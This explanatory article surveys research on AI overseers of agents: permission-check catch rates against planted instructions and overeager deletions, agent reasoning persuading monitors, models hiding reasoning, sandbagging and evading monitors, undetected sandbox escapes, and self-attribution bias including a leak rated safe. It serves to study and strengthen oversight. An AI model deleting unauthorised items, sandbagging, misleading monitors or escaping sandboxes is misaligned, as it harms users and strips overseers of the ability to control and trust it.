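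Even within one company's results, the catch rate depends on which cases are tested. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks in which planted instructions led the agent to run malicious code or send data out. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say Auto-review mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed.

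Anthropic commissioned a shared test from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each, using instructions hidden in material that the agents read. No attempt succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

But with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. The test compares agents together with their safeguards, so it can't show which overseer is better.

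### An independent test on ambiguous requests

The ambiguous prompts in *Measuring the Permission Gate* asked an agent in auto mode to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many items they might cover, and how serious a mistake would be. The researchers determined in advance which items each user had authorised. Other items with very similar names belonged to someone else or were still in use.

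The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 actions, or 81%, compared with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic found on real overeager actions. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% with permission checks switched off.

Unreviewed file edits explain part of the gap. The agent often couldn't find the usual command, so it edited a file inside the project that listed the jobs or stored items. All 51 harmful edits got through. This happened partly because the test kept those lists inside the project. But some real projects also store the settings for live systems in project files, and undoing an edit later doesn't help much if it has already shut something down.

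The overseer still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160 it did review. It also blocked 31.9% of the sound ones, so its catch rate of 29.7% was slightly lower than its false-alarm rate. Its sensitivity, d', was about −0.06, practically zero. Overall, its verdicts on these actions gave no useful information about which ones the user had authorised, and a more suspicious overseer would have blocked more of both the harmful and the sound actions.

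The overseer became more suspicious when the stakes were higher. On tasks involving live or shared systems, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, counting the unreviewed edits, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It seems to have responded to the risk without getting better at judging whether an action was permitted.

It may also have relied on how sweeping a command looked. The miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, when the request named a single item, and fell to 77.6% when the request covered a wide range. The researchers suggest that a command deleting one of a colleague's branches looks routine, while a batch deletion attracts attention. But the uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap, and the pattern is weaker within each type of task.

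Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, and someone had noticed each of them. The independent test deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and telling them apart could require knowing who owned a job. The agent could look up the owner, but the overseer couldn't read the result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes the two miss rates as measurements of different workloads, so they don't contradict each other.

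The test and auto mode's policy also use different standards. The test counts an action as sound if it affects only authorised items, even if the user only hinted at it. Auto mode's policy requires a clear request before a risky action, so some of the 22 false alarms may have been correct under it. The harmful actions are harder to excuse, because the user had authorised none of them under either standard.

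A model judged each action against the list of authorised items, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Changing all six disputed judgments would move the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The results come from one agent model and the April 2026 version of auto mode, which predates Anthropic's announcement of the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Those changes might help with some branch deletions, but the overseer could not determine who owns a computing job from the state of a code project.

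## When the agent's reasoning persuades the overseer

An overseer that can't tell who owns a computing job could often find an answer in the agent's reasoning trace, the text in which most current agents work through a problem before or while they act. The trace may show that the agent looked up the owner, or it may contain only the agent's assertion that the job belongs to the user. An overseer that reads the trace gets useful facts mixed with the agent's case for its action, and it can't always tell them apart.

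### How to test for persuasion

An overseer that approves a harmful action after reading the agent's reasoning might have approved it anyway. To find out, a researcher can have the overseer judge the same action twice under the same policy, once with the reasoning and once without. If the overseer approves the action only when it sees the reasoning, the reasoning persuaded it.

Reasoning can also change a verdict for the better, so a full test has to count four kinds of change.

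| Action | Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Effect of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Reject | Accept | Persuades the overseer to miss it |
| Harmful | Accept | Reject | Exposes it |
| Sound | Reject | Accept | Clears it |
| Sound | Accept | Reject | Causes a false alarm, as detailed accounts sometimes do |

The overall effect follows from the counts:

change in catch rate = (exposed − persuaded) / harmful actions

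change in false-alarm rate = (new false alarms − cleared) / sound actions

Suppose an overseer judges 100 harmful actions and 100 sound ones. Without seeing the agent's reasoning, it rejects 80 of the harmful actions and 10 of the sound ones. After reading the reasoning, it is persuaded to accept 10 harmful actions it had rejected, but it rejects 5 it had accepted. It also accepts 7 sound actions it had rejected and rejects 1 it had accepted. The catch rate falls from 80% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 4%, so d', which measures how well the overseer tells harmful actions from sound ones, rises from about 2.1 to 2.4. Examples of agents persuading an overseer to accept harmful actions therefore don't settle whether it should read their reasoning.

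Some verdicts also change by chance. Weng and colleagues found that judges contradicted themselves on up to 6.8% of identical prompts, which would be about four items in a test of 60. A long trace might also distract an overseer without convincing it. A researcher could check for that by adding neutral text of the same length.

### A small monitor and a stronger one

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) ran a version of this test on models that had learned to pursue the wrong goal. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, by reinforcement learning. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

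The experiment had five settings, each with its own training run. In one, the model was rewarded for complying with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, the model advised on a choice and was rewarded for recommending the safer option, the riskier option, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff, depending on the setting.

Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed what it had learned. For example, a model that had learned to recommend immediate payoffs was told to favour long-term benefit. On test questions, all five models followed their constitutions less and less as training went on. They also became better at justifying their violations. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff, reasoning that "I may not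 even need it in a year".

The monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct without the extra training. Given the constitution and the agent's final answer, it judged whether the answer respected the spirit of the constitution. It then judged the same answer with the reasoning included. Howe and Carroll counted how often the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. That number rose over training in all five settings.

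When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable Google model, replaced the original monitor, the agent's reasoning fooled it in only zero to two of about 60 cases, however much training the agent had received, and the upward trend disappeared. The sample is small, and two cases in 60 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

The rise for the small monitor may partly reflect the agents breaking their constitutions more often as training went on. Howe and Carroll report how many violations the monitor approved because of the reasoning, not what share of all violations these were. They also count only one of the four kinds of change. The reasoning may also have helped the monitor catch some violations or clear some sound answers, in which case reading it did less harm than the count suggests.

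The results warrant caution for other reasons too. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they give no margins of error. The monitor was the same model the agents were trained from, which may have affected its verdicts. In the four settings about choices, the prompt also asked the agent what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the constitution, which makes an excuse more likely. When they dropped that question and told the agents to follow the constitution rigorously, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. No developer would knowingly train a model entirely on rewards that contradict its later instructions. Howe and Carroll ask what would happen if only 5% of the training data contradicted those instructions, but do not answer the question.

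The contrast between the two monitors is the most useful result because both read the same kind of reasoning. It suggests that a weak monitor may be better off not reading the agent's reasoning, while a stronger one can read it with much less risk.

Developers who need to check many actions often use a small, cheap model first and send only suspicious cases to a better one. Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor persuaded by the agent's reasoning has no reason to pass the case on. The same problem would arise in a system like auto mode, where the second stage reviews only what the first stage flags.

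### Why honest reasoning can mislead

Howe and Carroll call what their agents did "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants by playing up the points in favour and playing down the points against. This is different from unfaithful reasoning, where the written trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. A trace can be both faithful and motivated if the model reached its decision through a biased argument.

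In the branch case, suppose the agent is keen to finish the job. It notices that nobody has changed the twelve branches in months, concludes that they are abandoned, and decides that "clean up old branches" must include them. Its observations are all true, and the trace accurately records how it decided, but the agent never asks whether a colleague might be coming back to one of the branches. An overseer looking for lies would find none, and one that followed the argument step by step might well agree with it.

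The argument is equally convincing to the overseer whether or not the agent believes it. Honest reasoning is in some ways harder to guard against than deceit, because a false statement may contradict something else in the transcript, while a one-sided selection of true statements need not.

The overseer can avoid being swayed too easily by the agent's reasoning if it asks how often it would see such a justification if the action were harmful. If an agent writes a plausible justification for nearly everything it does, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the justification should barely affect the verdict. Specific facts that the overseer can confirm, such as "The user listed these branches in their second message", should count for much more.

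While an agent was breaking into real systems, its reasoning convinced some of Anthropic's monitors that the systems were simulated. The agent didn't need to hide anything for this to happen.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that altering an agent's reasoning led judges to accept more failed work, even though the agent's actions were the same. It also found that warning the judges or withholding the reasoning mostly made them stricter rather than better at telling successful work from failed work.

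### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic hides the agent's prose from auto mode's overseer so that the agent can't talk the overseer into a bad decision. For example, Anthropic says an agent might write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier." Anthropic also removes the agent's descriptions of its commands, so the overseer sees only the user's messages and the bare commands.

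Anthropic tried other combinations before it settled on showing the overseer the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the overseer also saw the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it did worse on the set of real overeager actions. The version that saw only the commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked legitimate requests because it couldn't see the user's messages, which alone can establish permission.

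The overseer here ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model than the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment, so if the agent's prose misled it, strong overseers can be persuaded too. But Anthropic added the agent's messages and the command results together, so either could have caused the decline. Anthropic's two explanations are that a shorter transcript is easier to read and that it leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict, and only the second involves persuasion.

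Anthropic also gives no figures for the comparison. Every action in that test set was harmful, so an overseer that became stricter but no more discerning would have scored better too. The commands-only version looks like an example of this. The version Anthropic chose isn't especially strict, since its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, but without the corresponding rate for the longer transcript, nobody outside the company can tell how much removing the prose improved the overseer's judgement.

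The agent's opinions can reach the overseer even when the agent's prose is hidden. An agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, and the overseer then sees the first agent's instructions where it expects the user's messages. If the main agent has decided that some branches are abandoned and tells a subagent to delete them, the deletion looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore runs the overseer when the agent delegates the task, while it is still clear that the instruction came from an agent, and again when the subagent returns its results.

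An overseer that can't see the results of commands also misses some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the overseer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

### What an overseer can learn only from the reasoning

An overseer has the most reason to read an agent's reasoning when the agent's actions don't look suspicious. An agent that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test, gives wrong answers that may look just like honest mistakes. An agent that recommends a supplier may have compared prices carefully or followed a hint it should have ignored. In both cases, the harm lies in why the agent acted, and the reasoning may be the only place the motive appears.

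Anthropic makes this argument too, although it built an overseer that doesn't read the agent's reasoning. It treats checking actions and reading the reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can stop an agent that conceals its motives if its action breaks a rule, and reading the reasoning might reveal the motives of an agent whose actions look harmless.

OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors everything its most capable models do with tools inside the company, including their reasoning, and can page people who can stop the work. It has added a similar system for customers' use of Astra, which it says takes significant computing power.

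*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If the actions and the reasoning both look fine, the monitor has no other evidence of a problem.

### The reasoning is becoming less revealing

Researchers have quickly lost some of their reason to expect that a model's written reasoning will expose serious misbehaviour. For a few years, a model could do only simple things without writing out its steps, so a complicated plan would have to appear in the trace.

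*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks how well AI agents can be monitored. The researchers wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. They find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about six minutes.

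Mathematics may not represent other kinds of work, but a separate estimate on a broader set of tasks is similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length, in the time a person would need, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. This is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be as short as eight minutes or as long as an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is so uncertain partly because their test is now almost too easy for Astra.

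A person can decide to delete a colleague's branches in much less than 15 minutes. An agent with these abilities could plan such an action and think of a reason for it without writing anything that would worry a monitor.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write. When OpenAI instructed models to follow rules about the content or form of their reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found in its tests that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

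The researchers told the models to control their reasoning in these tests, so the results show what models can do when asked. AISI gives no figure for how often they do it unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

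OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. This may be too reassuring. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), which uses the common term "chain of thought" for the reasoning trace, distinguishes why a model acted from which steps it took. An agent may have to write down the steps of a long task but not its motive. In the branch case, the trace might carefully list branches and dates, all needed for the job, without mentioning whose work the branches contain.

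Less revealing reasoning also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better, and Astra probably does. But if the monitor relies partly on what the agent writes, some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that Astra's reasoning doesn't reveal. OpenAI advises taking the limits of its monitoring into account when interpreting its alignment results.

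A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with 32% for a newer model from an unnamed company and less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

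The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The ones it missed were presumably simpler, and simple escapes are the ones a capable model is most likely to manage without written reasoning. If so, the monitor might not have caught many more by also reading the agent's reasoning. AISI's test doesn't settle this, because the monitor never saw that reasoning.

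AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm, and says that they typically review both its actions and its reasoning. That reasoning can be worth reading even when it reveals less. Suppose that incriminating reasoning accompanies 80% of harmful actions and, because of misunderstandings, 1% of sound ones. Incriminating reasoning then multiplies the odds of harm by 80, and innocent-looking reasoning divides them by about five. If the 80% falls to 30%, incriminating reasoning still multiplies the odds by 30, but innocent-looking reasoning divides them by only about 1.4. As models write less about what they are doing, an admission remains strong evidence of harm, but the lack of one becomes weak evidence that an action is sound.

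### When to show the overseer the reasoning

An overseer that decides whether the user authorised an action should usually see the user's messages and the action, but not the agent's reasoning. The agent's opinion about what the user meant adds little to what the user wrote. If the overseer needs a fact, such as who owns a branch, it should look the fact up or get it from a trusted source rather than rely on the agent's word. This matters more for a small, cheap monitor, which is easier to persuade, and for any first check whose approvals nobody reviews.

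A monitor that looks for sandbagging or hidden aims after the agent has acted should read the agent's reasoning, because the actions alone may show no sign of either. A developer can limit the risk of persuasion by having the monitor judge each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and flagging the transcript if the monitor rejects either version. The reasoning then can't clear a transcript that the monitor would reject without it.

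In the earlier example with 100 harmful and 100 sound actions, this arrangement would catch 85% of the harmful actions, more than either input alone. But its false-alarm rate would be 11%, compared with 4% for the overseer that read everything, because it no longer uses the reasoning to clear sound actions. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, that would mean about 700 extra false alarms for each extra catch. That many might be tolerable if a filter or another model handles the flags, but not if they go straight to people who can read only 50 transcripts a week.

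Graders of finished work should rely on the result where they can check it directly, for instance by running the code. Where they can't, the agent's reasoning may help them understand what it did, and a grader that ignores it may fail good work. Using the reasoning to set the reward in training adds a risk. Howe and Carroll note, citing earlier research, that penalising a model for what its reasoning contains can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. That would make the reasoning less useful to every other overseer that reads it.

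## When a detailed account makes the overseer more suspicious

An agent's account of its work can also lead an overseer to reject sound work. In a September 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues showed five overseers the same recommendations but varied the detail in the accounts of how an assistant had checked them. The overseers missed almost no errors at any level of detail, but some rejected far more of the correct recommendations when the account was more detailed.

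### A French restaurant in Nashville

The experiment used 19 tasks built from real Yelp reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that fits a budget and has good food and service. The overseer sees four candidate restaurants with their price tiers, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and the assistant's recommendation.

In the correct version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which is in the second of four price tiers. In the wrong version, it recommends Chateau West, which is in the third tier, and one of the excerpts describes an "$80 substandard meal for two". Every wrong recommendation in the experiment fails exactly one criterion, and the overseer can always see the review that reveals the failure.

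The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the account at four levels:

- No account, only the recommendation.
- A concise account of four steps, such as reading the criteria and choosing the best match.
- A detailed account of seven steps, with a separate check of each criterion.
- The same account with an eighth step, in which the assistant claims to have re-examined one criterion and confirmed it. For a wrong recommendation, this is the criterion that the restaurant fails, so the claim is false.

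All the accounts were generated from a template, and they often say that the assistant checked something but rarely say what it found. In the budget step for Chateau West, for instance, the assistant reviews the available evidence and concludes that the restaurant satisfies the criterion, without mentioning any price.

The researchers also varied whether each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Without labels, the overseer can't tell which restaurant served the $80 meal, though the price tiers still show it that Chateau West is the most expensive.

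The overseers were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and three open models, MiniMax M2.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B. Their instructions described them as independent quality-control reviewers, warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and told them to check its claims against the evidence. Each overseer judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

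### More false alarms and almost no misses

The table gives the results for all five overseers together when the reviews had no labels.

| Account | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with re-examination | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

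In 98% of their catches, the overseers named the criterion that the restaurant actually failed, so they were not catching errors just by rejecting everything. A false claim to have verified that criterion didn't deter them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the overseers' criterion (c) but not their sensitivity (d'). The overseers clearly rejected more sound work, but the division between c and d' depends on very few judgments. Without an account or labels, the overseers missed four of 285 wrong recommendations, and with a detailed account they missed none. When the catch rate is near 100%, a tiny change in it greatly changes both measures, so those four misses account for more than half of the shift in c. If the overseers had still missed four with a detailed account, c would have moved only to about −1.2, and d' would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.9. The overseers may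 therefore also have become worse at telling sound work from faulty work, but the errors were too easy to catch for the experiment to show it.

The effect was concentrated in the three open models. The next table gives their false-alarm rates with no account and with the fullest one.

| Overseer | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
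| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, one Claude model rose from 22% to 30% and the other from 26% to 37%. These rises could be due to chance, since there were only 19 tasks. With labels, neither model showed a clear trend.

False alarms rose most between the concise account and the detailed one, then levelled off, even though the fullest account was longer still. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the overseers were reacting to claims of verification and not simply to length. That seems likely, but they didn't try neutral text of the same length, which would have been a more direct test.

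### Missing labels and missing proof

To find out why the overseers rejected correct recommendations, the researchers had two models sort the reasons given for all 934 false alarms. Two people sorted a sample of 103 and mostly agreed with the models.

Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. The complaint was reasonable, and adding labels eliminated it. Across all the accounts, false alarms fell from about 52% of correct recommendations to 30%. An overseer of a coding agent could have the same trouble with a list of dates and authors that didn't name the branches.

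The other main cause was that overseers treated "not confirmed" as "wrong". If no review mentions the service at Le Sel, for example, an overseer that wants proof of every criterion will reject the recommendation, even though nothing suggests that the service is bad. About half of the false alarms that remained with labels were of this kind. By one count, their number rose from 11 to 22 for MiniMax M2.5 and from 3 to 15 for Qwen3-Next 80B as the account grew more detailed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer list of claims gives the overseer more that it can fail to confirm.

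In nearly all the other labeled false alarms, the overseer cited real evidence against the restaurant. Some of these alarms may be defensible, because a restaurant can meet every criterion and still have a bad review.

Adding labels eliminated the first complaint but helped less than that suggests. Rejections for lack of confirmation rose from about 60 to about 170, so the overseer probably rejected some of the same recommendations for a different reason. Labels also did not reduce the effect of a detailed account. Qwen3-Next 80B's false-alarm rate was 38 percentage points higher with the fullest account than with none when labels were missing, and 40 points higher when they were present. The increases for the other two open models were also slightly larger with labels. Missing labels therefore explain much of why these overseers rejected so many correct recommendations, but not why a detailed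 account made them reject more.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a similar effect when the reviewer had to write the explanation. They gave five models correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. When they asked for an explanation and a corrected version as well as a verdict, the models rejected more of the correct code. An overseer may find more to object to whenever the agent's account or the overseer's own instructions prompt it to go through the work point by point.

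### Confidence as a warning sign

A developer could try to filter out these false alarms by sending only the overseer's less confident rejections to a person, but this may not work for every overseer. In the experiment, each overseer rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 27B averaged 91.3 when it rightly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap. Qwen3-Next 80B, which raised the most false alarms, averaged 94.9 and 94.4, so its confidence ratings were practically useless for spotting them.

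The filter might not work for the other overseers either. It would have to separate wrong rejections from correct ones, but Chen and colleagues compare wrong rejections only with correct acceptances.

### What the extra suspicion costs

Chen and colleagues work out the cost of a detailed account for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, using the error rates without labels. If a miss and a false alarm each cost one unit, the totals are:

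no account: 7 misses + 195 false alarms = 202 units

detailed account: 0 misses + 300 false alarms = 300 units

The detailed account prevents seven misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it helps overall only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. For some kinds of work, preventing those misses would be worth the extra false alarms.

But few overseers work where half of everything is wrong. If p is the base rate, the general rule is

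break-even cost of a miss = 15 × (1 − p) / p

For a detailed account to be worthwhile at a base rate of 1 in 100, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1 in 1,000, it would have to be about 15,000 times as bad. These figures are very rough because the seven misses per 1,000 are scaled up from the four that the overseers actually made. If the true difference in misses is zero, a detailed account is never worthwhile.

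For overseers that react this way, Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before the overseer sees it. They also suggest having one model check the account and another judge the work, so that the account can't affect the second model's cut-off.

### Why explanations make other judges more trusting

Explanations instead made judges less suspicious in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 14 models judged answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. When an ordinary explanation was added, the rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones. The judges' criterion became more lenient by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in d', which measures how well they told correct answers from wrong ones.

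Gemma 3 27B was an overseer in both experiments. A detailed account raised its false-alarm rate on restaurants from 37% to 58%, while an explanation cut its false-alarm rate on images from 33% to 18%. So whether false alarms rise or fall can't depend only on which model is the overseer.

One difference is how easily the overseer could recognize the disproof. In the restaurant tasks, it was a sentence of text or a price tier. The judges of images could always see the image, but on average they could answer only 52% of the questions themselves, so they often couldn't recognize the disproof in it. When Cai and colleagues also tried easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%, a smaller drop than on the harder questions. Disproof that an overseer can understand seems to partly protect it from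 persuasion.

The overseer's strength also matters, especially when it has no evidence to check. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to general-knowledge questions from memory, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and 23.2% were correct. The table converts the results for four of the judges into catch rates and false-alarm rates.

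| Judge | Catch rate, answer only | Catch rate, with reasoning | False alarms, answer only | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made the small judge much more trusting and two of the three strong judges much more suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84%, but mainly because it rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, and most of the answers were wrong. Its d', calculated with the formulas, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. If half the answers had been correct, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%.

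An overseer's strength relative to the agent may matter more than its strength alone. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks convincing even when the answer is wrong.

An overseer's strength can't explain in general whether a detailed account makes it more suspicious or more trusting, though. Among the judges of general knowledge, the weak ones became more trusting and the strong ones often became more suspicious. But among the overseers of restaurant recommendations, the open models became the most suspicious, and they are probably weaker than the two Claude models.

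The content of the accounts may explain more. The explanations of images gave specific reasons for the answer, such as which line on a chart ended second from the bottom. The restaurant accounts mostly claimed that the assistant had checked. Cai and colleagues also tested similar text, which described examining the image carefully but gave no details about it. This made the judges slightly more likely to reject both wrong and correct answers. When they attached an explanation from a different question, false alarms rose from 23% to 54%.

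Even true statements can make an overseer more suspicious if they are irrelevant. Tu and colleagues inserted four unrelated facts at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of the answers, down from 49%, although the answers were the same.

An account may therefore persuade an overseer when it gives specific reasons that fit the answer, and raise suspicion when it only claims diligence or contains something out of place. That would explain how accounts could make Gemma 3 27B either more or less suspicious. But the empty text about images had a much smaller effect than the restaurant accounts, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

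The type of question might also matter, because an argument can change how a rule seems to apply (for instance, whether "old branches" includes those on the shared server) but can't change a fact such as the price of a meal. Howe and Carroll's small monitor could see both the rules and the answer, yet the agent's reasoning still led it to dismiss violations it had caught. The evidence for this distinction is weak, however, because explanations misled the judges of images on questions of fact, and Howe and Carroll's stronger monitor mostly resisted persuasion on a question of permission.

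### Untested parts of the explanation

No experiment has varied the visibility of the disproof, the strength of the overseer, the type of question and the content of the account while keeping everything else the same. The explanation comes from comparing studies that used different models, tasks and instructions, and any of those differences could have produced the opposite results.

The restaurant tasks would be a good place to test it. Researchers could replace the claims of having checked with specific findings, such as a quotation from a review, and see whether the overseers became more trusting. They could also hide the review that disproves the claim. Chen and colleagues say their result doesn't cover errors whose disproof is hidden from the overseer, and in those cases the overseer might well believe a false claim of verification.

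The suspicion may also depend on the set-up. The 19 tasks all involve choosing a restaurant, and the template accounts are more repetitive and less informative than most agents' reasoning. The instructions warned the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have encouraged them to demand proof. The two overseers that resisted the effect come from the same company and differ from the other three in several ways, so the experiment can't show why they resisted it. The explanation about missing proof relies on the overseers' stated reasons, which may not be their real reasons for rejecting.

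## When the overseer and the agent share a conversation or a model

In most of the experiments on explanations, the overseer judged work it had not produced. In practice, an overseer is often much closer to the agent. For example, a programmer who has just watched an agent write a patch (a set of changes to a program) may ask that agent whether the patch is safe to use, and the agent then oversees itself.

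An overseer and an agent can share a conversation, a model, a model family (the related models that one developer releases), or a set of instructions and assumptions. Each kind of sharing tends to lead to a different mistake.

| What they share | Predicted mistake | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The overseer judges an action more favourably as its own earlier turn than in a fresh context | A fresh context |
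| Model | The overseer favours its own work even in a fresh context | A different model |
| Model family | The overseer favours its relatives' work or overlooks the same faults | A model from another developer |
| Instructions or assumptions | Unrelated overseers make the same mistake | A clearer policy or new information |

### Rating its own last action

A model has self-attribution bias if it judges an action more favourably when the conversation presents that action as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for it. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation described the action and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as something the model had already done, and the user then asked about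 it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

One test used real bugs from open-source projects. Models wrote patches and rated them for correctness, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

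In a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. These figures are for one monitor, either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 (one is named in the paper's text and the other in a caption).

If the ratings form two equally wide bell curves, d' equals √2 × z(AUROC), so d' fell from about 3.3 to 1.7. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor would then catch about 67% of failing patches instead of 98%. Adjusting the cut-off can't fully fix this, because the ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together.

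In another test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the code, disguised as comments from the project's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed them and written insecure code. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. Since all the patches were insecure, each extra approval was a failure to catch insecure code.

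The computer-use tests involved emails, links and pop-ups. In one simulation, an agent under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Cases where it rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common. The model could evidently recognise the danger, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low ratings.

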